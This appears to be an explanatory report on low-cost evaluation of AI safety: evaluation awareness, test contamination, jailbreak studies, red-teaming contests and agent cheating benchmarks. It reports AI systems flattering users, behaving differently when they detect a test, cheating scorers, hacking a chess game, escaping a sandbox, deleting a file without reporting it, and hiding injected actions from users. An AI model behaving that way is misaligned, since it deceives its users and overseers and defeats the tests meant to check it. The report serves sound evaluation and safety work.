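The researchers first asked 37 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest current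 systems could well do better.

Much of this skill came from recognising the format of benchmarks, which tend to have features such as multiple-choice options and stiff wording. The researchers used a set of 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmarks and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance because they had been classifying anything in benchmark format as a test.

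Models may still contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, even if they don't use it in their answers. In another experiment, rewording the questions made some models' answers less accurate than chance, but a simple classifier reading their internal activity could still separate tests from real use almost perfectly.

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, but this is less clear than the usual warning suggests. The researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, first plainly and then with different framings. Models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response cut this to 13.2%, which fits the warning, but telling them that the situation was real cut it further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made a few models comply more often, one of them by 30 percentage points.

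So wording changed safety behaviour, but the models did not simply behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The experiment also varied what the researchers told the models, not whether the models had worked out for themselves that they were in a test. In one eight-billion-parameter model, the researchers altered the internal signal directly. Attack success rose by about 7.5 points when they pushed the signal towards "evaluation" and fell by about the same amount when they pushed it towards "deployment". Nayan and colleagues conclude that test scores overstate how safe models are in real use, but these two results suggest the opposite.

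The results also depended on the grader, which matters for testers on a budget. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the plain request, 21 showed a significant difference with an AI grader and one did with a keyword search.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) may explain some of the confusion. Zhuang and Aranguri studied the reasoning that the model Qwen3-32B wrote before answering. Sometimes it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and sometimes that the user might be testing its limits. They collected 500 answers to each of 55 harmful prompts that had produced many such remarks.

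| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

When the model mentioned a test, it refused 44.7% of the time overall, ten points more than when it mentioned none. On the same prompts, it complied 57.3% of the time if it suspected a test of ability and 25.2% if it suspected a test of safety, so this gap can't be explained by blatant prompts causing both suspicion and refusal, though they might do so. The researchers also inserted remarks about being tested into the model's reasoning to test for cause and effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the result. The correlations are therefore the firmer evidence, though they come mainly from one model.

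This complicates the main technical remedy, which is to suppress the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour changes. In Qwen3-32B, suppression reduced suspicion of an ability test more than suspicion of a safety test. A tester who knows only that overall test awareness fell by half can't tell whether suspicion of a safety test, the kind associated with refusal, fell at all. Users can suppress the signal only in open-weight models.

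Neither paper compares homemade tests with laboratory ones. The findings on format suggest that a single question in a user's own words should be harder to recognise as a test than a benchmark item, because it lacks the usual layout and the model can't have read about it. But an amateur who builds a fake company for an agent to work in will probably leave more clues, such as an empty inbox, than a laboratory with months to work on it. Requests for something terrible with no context also look like tests, whoever writes them. Tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT traffic, should be the hardest to recognise, and outsiders can approximate them with the public WildChat collection.

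A user can easily check whether a model can distinguish tests from real use by mixing 50 test prompts with 50 real messages from WildChat and asking the model which are which. If it can't distinguish them, there is less reason to worry that it behaves differently during tests. If it can, it may still not do so unless asked, so it also helps to search any visible reasoning for mentions of a test.

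### Which model answered?

All of this assumes that the tester knows which model gave the answers. A company can update a model without changing its name, send some requests to a cheaper model, or compress the parameters to save money. These changes need not be attempts to cheat. Anthropic, for example, openly told customers that another model would answer some of Fable 5's queries. Leaderboards have the same problem. Singh and colleagues note that the version on Chatbot Arena is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use.

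Statistics can show that two interfaces behave differently. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times and measures the difference between the two sets of answers, for example by comparing how often each answer occurs. The tester then randomly reassigns each prompt's answers between the two interfaces and measures the difference again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two interfaces probably differ.

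Testers can compare two interfaces cheaply by asking for short answers. For example, if a tester asks for a random number from one to ten, and one interface returns seven 30% of the time and the other 40%, about 350 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 30% and 32%, the tester would need about 8,400 answers from each for the same chance. With 20 input tokens and five output tokens per question, 8,400 answers would cost about $6 per interface at the Opus 4.1 prices used earlier.

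The test has limits that money doesn't fix:

- It needs something to compare with. For an open-weight model the tester can run the original file, but for a closed model the only reference is another seller of the same model or answers saved from an earlier date.
- A difference doesn't reveal its cause. A new system prompt, another temperature or a change of hardware can all shift the answers without any change of model.
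- Finding no difference doesn't prove that the models are the same. A company that reroutes only dangerous requests will pass any test made of random numbers.
- A monitor that runs every day at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changes.

A sensible tester would therefore include some of the safety prompts in the comparison and run it before and after the main test. Even then, the result covers only the tester's own account, because a company could serve one model to accounts that seem to belong to testers and another to everyone else.

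Downloading the weights removes this doubt but doesn't solve the other problems. An open-weight model may have trained on the test, or its developer may have picked it from 27 candidates because of a lucky score. Evaluation awareness also remains a concern, since all 37 models in the study of it were open-weight.

### Public prompts or secret ones?

Anyone can inspect a public prompt and complain that it is ambiguous or harmless, but anyone can also train a model on it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks, published all 43,090 prompts in the trial version of its safety test. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) warned that publication would weaken the test over time and that later versions would probably not be fully open.

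*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Half of the prompts form a practice set for developers, and the other half form a confidential set for official grades. MLCommons openly published a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest on request, though it now describes the whole practice set as public. It also holds prompts in reserve to replace stale ones.

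MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so they should be equally hard, an advantage that rewritten benchmarks lack. If a model scores noticeably better on the practice set, it has probably learned the practice prompts. With 12,000 prompts in each set and scores near 95%, a gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

But only MLCommons can make that comparison. It also keeps the details of its AI graders secret, because a developer who had them could filter a model's answers and get a perfect score for a model that isn't perfectly safe. Outsiders can read the published prompts and the grading standard, but this secrecy means they can't check an official grade. The people who built the benchmark include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, so readers also have to trust them to keep the official prompts from colleagues who train models.

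A secret test is harder to trust if its keeper has something to sell. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company may run a secret test while also selling access or consulting to the developers it grades. They propose hiding the prompts, answer keys and scoring rules but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. American college admissions tests work roughly this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests combining a fixed set of prompts, which allows comparison over time, with secret ones that the keeper regularly replaces.

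A secret prompt stops being secret when a tester sends it to a hosted model, because it passes through the company's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the company could log it and later train on it. A promise not to keep logs helps only if the tester believes it. In August 2026 Google announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others, in which a small Gemini model ran in a sealed computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the model's parameters from the testers. The environment belongs to Google's cloud business, so the testers still depend on Google's technology. The model also still receives the prompts and may detect that they are a test.

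Official tests are also easier for a provider to detect than a user's own. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), thousands of harmful prompts would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels the provider has approved. The provider therefore knows when a test is under way. A user who sends 100 of their own prompts from an ordinary account gets the same treatment as other customers, at least until the abuse detection notices them.

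Keeping test prompts secret also protects a test only for a limited time. MLCommons reports that 26 benchmarks rated under a scheme called BenchRisk had a median score of 5 out of 100 for how long they would stay useful. AILuminate scored 75, and MLCommons still expects it to degrade. Users' private prompts stay useful longest if they are run only on downloaded models. After one test on a hosted model, the safest option is to treat the prompts as used up and publish them, so that others can at least check whether they were fair.

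### How developers can game their own tests

A developer's private test can mislead even without contamination, because the developer chooses the test. Suppose a company has five sound, independent tests for the same danger. A model that deserves its safety claim nearly always passes each test, and one that doesn't passes each test 10% of the time. The undeserving model will pass at least one of the five 41% of the time. If the company reports only a test that the model passed, that pass is about 2.4 times as likely from a deserving model as from an undeserving one, instead of about ten times. The company can also leave out a bad score on a well-known public benchmark, but an outsider can run the benchmark and publish the score.

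Weak effort is harder to spot. When developers test for a dangerous ability, a low score is good news, and the easiest way to get one is to put little effort into the test. A model that succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts will probably fail if it gets one attempt, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Poor tools, short time limits and unskilled testers also lower the score. The weak effort needn't be deliberate, since a team under pressure to release a model has little reason to keep working on a test that already shows what the company hoped for.

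Bugs, like gaming, often make models look safer than they are. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists faults its authors found in their own safety-testing software, including six that had this effect. The paper says that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default", and that nobody looks for a bug after such a result. Users' tests have the same problem, and their software is probably worse. But other people can rerun a user's test on a public model and find the fault, whereas a fault in a private test may go unnoticed until someone inside the company doubts the favorable result.

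## What have low-cost outside tests found?

Outside testers have found serious weaknesses for very little money. One team got harmful answers to all 50 of its prompts for under $50. Within days, ChatGPT's users noticed a fault that OpenAI's own tests had let through. Outside tests have also supported some developers' claims. They are usually better at showing that a model has a weakness than at showing which of two good models is safer. News reports have misstated several of the results.

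### DeepSeek R1 and 50 prompts

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that described a round of training meant to make the model harmless but gave no safety benchmark scores. Eleven days later, the networking company Cisco published its own test of R1 in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025). The researchers applied an automated jailbreak to 50 randomly chosen HarmBench prompts, and R1 gave a harmful answer to every one. Cisco put the cost of the test at under $50.

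Cisco compared R1 with five other models. The last column of the table gives the exact 95% interval for 50 prompts.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The attack succeeded on all 50 prompts against DeepSeek's R1, which is strong evidence that R1 is highly vulnerable to it. If the attack worked on only 90% of such prompts, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of succeeding on all 50. But 50 prompts are too few to show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, against which the attack succeeded on 48. The headlines were still about DeepSeek.

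Wired reported in a headline that DeepSeek's guardrails had failed every test on its "AI chatbot". The article explained that the researchers had run a downloaded copy of the model, so they did not test any filters on DeepSeek's website or app. The result also doesn't show how R1 answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, because Cisco applied one to every prompt.

Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. Earlier that month it had launched AI Defense, a product for protecting AI applications, and evidence that a popular model had weak safeguards could help sell it. That is a reason to check the finding rather than dismiss it. Anyone can draw another 50 prompts from HarmBench, but repeating the test would also require Cisco's attack or one equally strong.

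DeepSeek did not answer Wired's request for comment. In September 2025, it published safety results in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 report in *Nature*. Guo, Yang and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that DeepSeek's separate risk controls raised it. This is compatible with Cisco's result, since GPT-4o also did badly in Cisco's test and Cisco tested R1 without the controls. Together, the results suggest that someone who downloads R1 should add their own filters.

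### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

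OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

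The complaints were free to produce, but they were not an evaluation, because users had no fixed prompts, no scoring rule and no count of ordinary answers. A popular screenshot of a flattering reply also encourages others to look for more. The complaints were still informative because many people noticed a change just after an update. OpenAI could then check the complaints against its own data, and it agreed with them.

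Users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and it believes this weakened the part of the signal that had kept flattery in check. People apparently liked individual flattering answers but disliked constant flattery. The update could easily have passed a test based on users' ratings of single answers.

OpenAI promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The case is strong evidence of a gap in the company's testing, but much weaker evidence that users would catch other faults as quickly. Flattery is easy to recognise, whereas few people could tell whether a model's advice on handling a virus was accurate.

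Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers users' complaints more systematically. The project has published 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 328 of them as sycophancy and 622 as destructive actions, and rated 121 of all the reports as severe. The project says the reported events are unverified. It also has no count of how often agents worked properly, so the collection can suggest what to test but can't provide a failure rate.

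### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model, which doesn't help a buyer choose between companies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four companies' models under the same conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its software sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on topics such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

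FAR.AI looked for "universal jailbreaks", which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For each model, it estimated how much someone using its software would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that works in every area, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
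| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The $58 is not what the test cost. At the higher prices used earlier for HarmBench, 300,000 graded answers would come to about $19,000. Nor is it what a jailbreak would sell for, as FAR.AI points out. It measures how hard a jailbreak is to find. In a simple version of the calculation, an attacker tries one attack after another at a cost of c each, and a share q of the attacks are universal. Then

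expected cost = c / q.

If each attack cost $1 to try, a figure of $58 would mean that about one in 58 was universal. The figure excludes the cost of anything the attacker would have to do afterwards, such as obtaining materials.

The $14,000 figure is less certain because it comes from a search that found nothing. If the expected cost of finding a jailbreak is C, the chance of spending S without success is about e^(−S/C). Suppose FAR.AI had spent $14,000 attacking one model and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true expected cost could still be as low as about $4,700. That would be 80 times the figure for Grok 4.5, so there would still be a large gap between the strongest and weakest models even if the $14,000 figure were much too high.

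FAR.AI notes that it tested a representative set of attacks, not every attack, and deliberately held some back. Its headline figures also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, which would cut the cost to a tenth under the simple formula. FAR.AI therefore says that the absence of a known universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

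Even so, the test is evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards work, because the same attacks broke two other models. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report this kind of check. For Fable 5, the result applies to the product as a whole, because Anthropic sends some dangerous questions to a different model.

The announcement includes no reply from xAI or Google. According to the announcement, every weakness belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence, and some successful jailbreaks used material anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. If that is right, the two companies could have done better with methods already in use elsewhere. FAR.AI has a stake in this conclusion, because it published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the leaderboard and suggests that governments require it when they buy AI. Its interest is more in policy than in sales, but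 a wide gap between models still helps its case for the standard.

FAR.AI also argues that the weakest accessible model matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. This argument applies even more strongly to open-weight models, but none of the four models on the first leaderboard was open-weight.

### Covert tests by government investigators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and published the results that November in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO has no AI product to sell, and because the tests were covert, the companies could not give its investigators a special version of the product.

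After talking with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Usage statistics showed that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were the most used platforms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D, so that readers of the results table could not match a company to an outcome.

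All four platforms GAO tested produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. The prompting was quick, but most individual testers couldn't afford this kind of checking, and without it nobody would know whether the plans were realistic.

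The sample is only four trials, with one scenario for each company's platform. If these were random draws from all such attempts, four successes would put the true success rate between 40% and 100%. For a single company, one success in one trial is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%. Each trial also took hours of work by investigators who kept going after being refused, so these rates would not apply to single prompts.

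Four trials are enough to refute a claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined person with an ordinary account. They can't show which company has the best safeguards. GAO did not name the platforms, and names would not have made a ranking possible because two platforms got one task and the other two got a different one.

GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This comparison matters because it concerns how much the chatbots added to what a search engine already offers. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators working on the same plans without AI, and its summary describes no such group. The time saved is therefore less certain than the fact that the chatbots produced the plans.

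According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety. In *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site that compares news coverage, found 11 outlets split over whether the safeguards had "failed". GAO's report said that the safeguards had triggered and that investigators had circumvented them, while one GAO investigator said that they had failed. In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (2026) wrote that guardrails failed to prevent investigators from developing detailed plans. That is accurate, but a reader who saw only the word "failed" might think that the chatbots had complied immediately, and not realize that an attacker could face obstacles such as a suspended account.

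GAO obtained plans from both Claude and ChatGPT, yet a few months later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. These results don't conflict, because a model with no known universal jailbreak can still give a dangerous answer to a patient person. FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of requests, whereas GAO needed only one plan per platform. GAO's investigators could also change course after a refusal, which people tend to do better than a program running through a list of attacks. In addition, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, after GAO's tests.

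### How often agents cheat

Safeguards against malicious users don't stop an agent from misbehaving when its user has done nothing wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

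The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across models from many developers. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

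| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are nine of the 20 models tested. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times. The total number of runs per model is unclear, but some scenarios must have had more than one variant. With one variant each, a model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, which 4.1% is not. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, even 125 runs on each of 20 models would cost about $4,600.

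The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With that many runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's score would mean roughly one case of cheating, and its interval would reach about 4%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either company and Grok 4.7 is too large for chance to explain.

An average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. GPT-6.2 Astra could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A company that planned to use it for work like that scenario would want to know this. Gray Swan does publish results for each environment, so buyers can look for such patterns.

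Nobody else can rerun the test, because Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private. The results are free for anyone to download and reuse.

Readers need to know about Gray Swan's extensive commercial ties. The firm tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest. Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models Gray Swan ranks.

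Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results don't look like simple favouritism. Google is a client, and one of its models ranked worst for cheating. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last in a test of resistance to planted instructions. But a developer that pays Gray Swan for private tests may learn what kinds of misbehaviour the firm looks for and train against them, much as companies could learn from private testing on Chatbot Arena.

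TechCrunch asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others for comment, but InternetUA's Ukrainian translation of its report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), includes no replies.

The low rates at the top apply only to tasks like Gray Swan's. In July 2026, UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. Newer models may have improved, but harder tasks also give an agent more reason to look for a shortcut. A buyer who needs an agent for security work would learn more from UK AISI's test than from an average over ordinary tasks.

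### Misread and revised percentages

Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of runs. Faisal makes the easy mistake of calling this 0.8% of scenarios, but there were only 25 scenarios, so 0.8% would be a fifth of one.

A second slip in the same article makes much more difference. Faisal reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron in 94.3% of 15 attempts. InternetUA gives 94.3% as the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. If every attack had the same independent chance p, then

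1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.943,

which makes p about 17%. The model is still easy to break, since an attacker can simply keep trying, but most single attacks would fail. By the same formula, the best score in that test, 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, works out at about 0.16% per attack. A reader who compared one model's chance over 15 attacks with another's chance on a single attack would get the difference between them badly wrong.

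Testers also revise their own figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat, and some of them hacked the game instead. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) notes that an August 2025 revision of the study replaced the figures reported in the press. In the revised version, OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs, compared with the 37% that Time magazine had reported in February 2025. That one-point change is far smaller than the margin of error on 123 runs, which is more than eight points either way, so early readers were not misled about o1-preview.

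The 88% figure for o3 is easy to misread. Palisade gave the models a task they could not complete honestly, so the figure is weak evidence of how often o3 would cheat on a task it could do. Palisade's test does have one clear advantage over Gray Swan's because other people can repeat it. Outsiders who reran the basic version got roughly the same rates.

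## What does crowdsourced red teaming add?

Public red-teaming contests find failures that fixed lists of prompts miss, because participants change their approach after each refusal. In two large contests run by Gray Swan, participants made every model tested fail at least once. Contests are much less useful for measuring how often a model fails, since the success rate depends on who took part, what earned prizes and how the organisers counted attempts. Developers usually supply the models and often help pay for the prizes, which gives them some control over what the public learns.

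### How a public contest works

Organisers of crowdsourced red teaming first have to recruit participants. In August 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge, where participants attacked models from eight developers. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and the non-profit SeedAI flew in 220 students. Gray Swan runs its contests on a website called the Arena, which has more than 23,000 participants, according to Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*.

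The organisers then choose target behaviours. Each is a specific failure with a rule for recognising it. One of the 21 tasks at DEF CON was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. In a later Gray Swan contest, one task was to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read, so the user would miss it.

Prizes influence what participants look for. At DEF CON, participants earned 20 points for a false claim about a historical figure and 50 for bias against a group, as KQED reported, and the top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Gray Swan's 2025 contest with UK AISI paid $171,800 to 161 people. Gray Swan (2025) lists prizes for finding many failures, being the first to break a particular model, and spotting harmless requests that models refused.

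Judging has to be quick, because participants want to know whether an attack worked before they try the next one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used for a contest in late 2025. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit only the attempts they wanted judged. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI grader scored whether the agent's reply hid the action from the user. In the earlier 2025 contest, participants who disagreed with the automated verdict could appeal to experts at UK AISI.

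The organisers also remove duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues deleted exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but still counted an attack with one word changed as new. Finally, developers receive the attacks on their models, and the public gets a paper and usually only part of the data.

| | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan and UK AISI, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
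| Length | 2½ days | 30 days | Three weeks |
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| Target tasks | 21 | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Accepted failures | 2,702 | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Failures per 100 attempts | 15.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The rate was lower in the Gray Swan contests than at DEF CON partly because the tasks were harder. At DEF CON, participants could score by getting a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake, and judges accepted 76% of submissions for that task, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. In the Gray Swan contests, participants had to make agents with simulated tools do things like leak medical records.

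Gray Swan now runs contests regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five further rounds between January and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened a $300,000 contest, its largest prize pool so far. Reflection, which has entered its own model, describes what appears to be the same contest as a three-week bounty for prompt injections against the agent software that companies ship. Results from shipped software should be closer to what customers experience than those from the late 2025 contest, for which the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters.

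### Why a crowd finds more than a list

Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in the late 2025 contest, and only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded. A tester who drew 100 of those attempts at random would have had a 61% chance of seeing no successes. But the participants together succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, so the participants had not yet found every failure.

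A list compiled from attacks on weak models can also make a strong model look invulnerable. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan published 95 of the contest's attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Withholding the rest makes sense, because they could help criminals. But a user who runs the public 95 against one of those closed models and finds that none of them work has learned almost nothing, because the organisers chose attacks that had already failed on those models.

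The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, also helped with the contest. It argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are most useful against models that already resist known attacks. Andy Zou of Gray Swan goes further in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warning that existing benchmarks can give "a false sense of security". Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to those benchmarks, but the Qwen results support it.

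A crowd can also bring knowledge that the people who write benchmarks lack. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024, more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. At DEF CON, participants used only 414 of the 17,469 conversations to look for harms that appeared in another language but not in English. A large crowd may miss such problems unless the organisers recruit people who can recognise them.

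DEF CON's 2024 event came closest to checking a developer's own account of its model. Its organisers asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a winner of the event, compares the card to a nutrition label. Looking for flaws missing from the card is a better use of a crowd than collecting individual bad answers, because an accepted report identifies a specific claim or omission that the developer can correct.

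A small share of participants may account for most of the activity in crowdsourced red teaming. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of it. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Inviting everyone may be valuable mainly for finding these few people. Gray Swan seems to agree, since the top ten in its 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and UK AISI.

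### Why the success rate is not a risk estimate

In ordinary use, most of what an agent reads contains no attack. The number of successful attacks is roughly

documents read × share containing an attack × success rate per attack.

Suppose an agent service reads a million documents a day and one in 100,000 contains an attack. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, the service would suffer one successful attack every 20 days, compared with five a day if 50% succeed. A contest doesn't measure the share of documents that contain an attack, and even its success rate may be far from a criminal's.

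Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, but the rates understate the risk from a criminal who reuses attacks that worked. They average over all attempts, including clumsy first tries. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again, so someone who has one of them has a far better chance than 0.5%.

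The rate also depends on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also met an AI grader's criteria, such as hiding what the agent had done, and about half of the replies in those cases did not. An agent that sent a stranger the user's files and then admitted it could therefore count as having resisted the attack. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the published rates, but only about eight times as vulnerable by the rate of harmful actions.

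The success rate also depends on what the successes are divided by. The 8,648 successes in that contest were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. For the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan's figures for individual models work out to 3.5% of chats overall, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the same contest, gives 12.7%, which it describes as a share of user sessions. Comparing one contest's lower rate with the other's higher rate would wrongly suggest a fourfold change.

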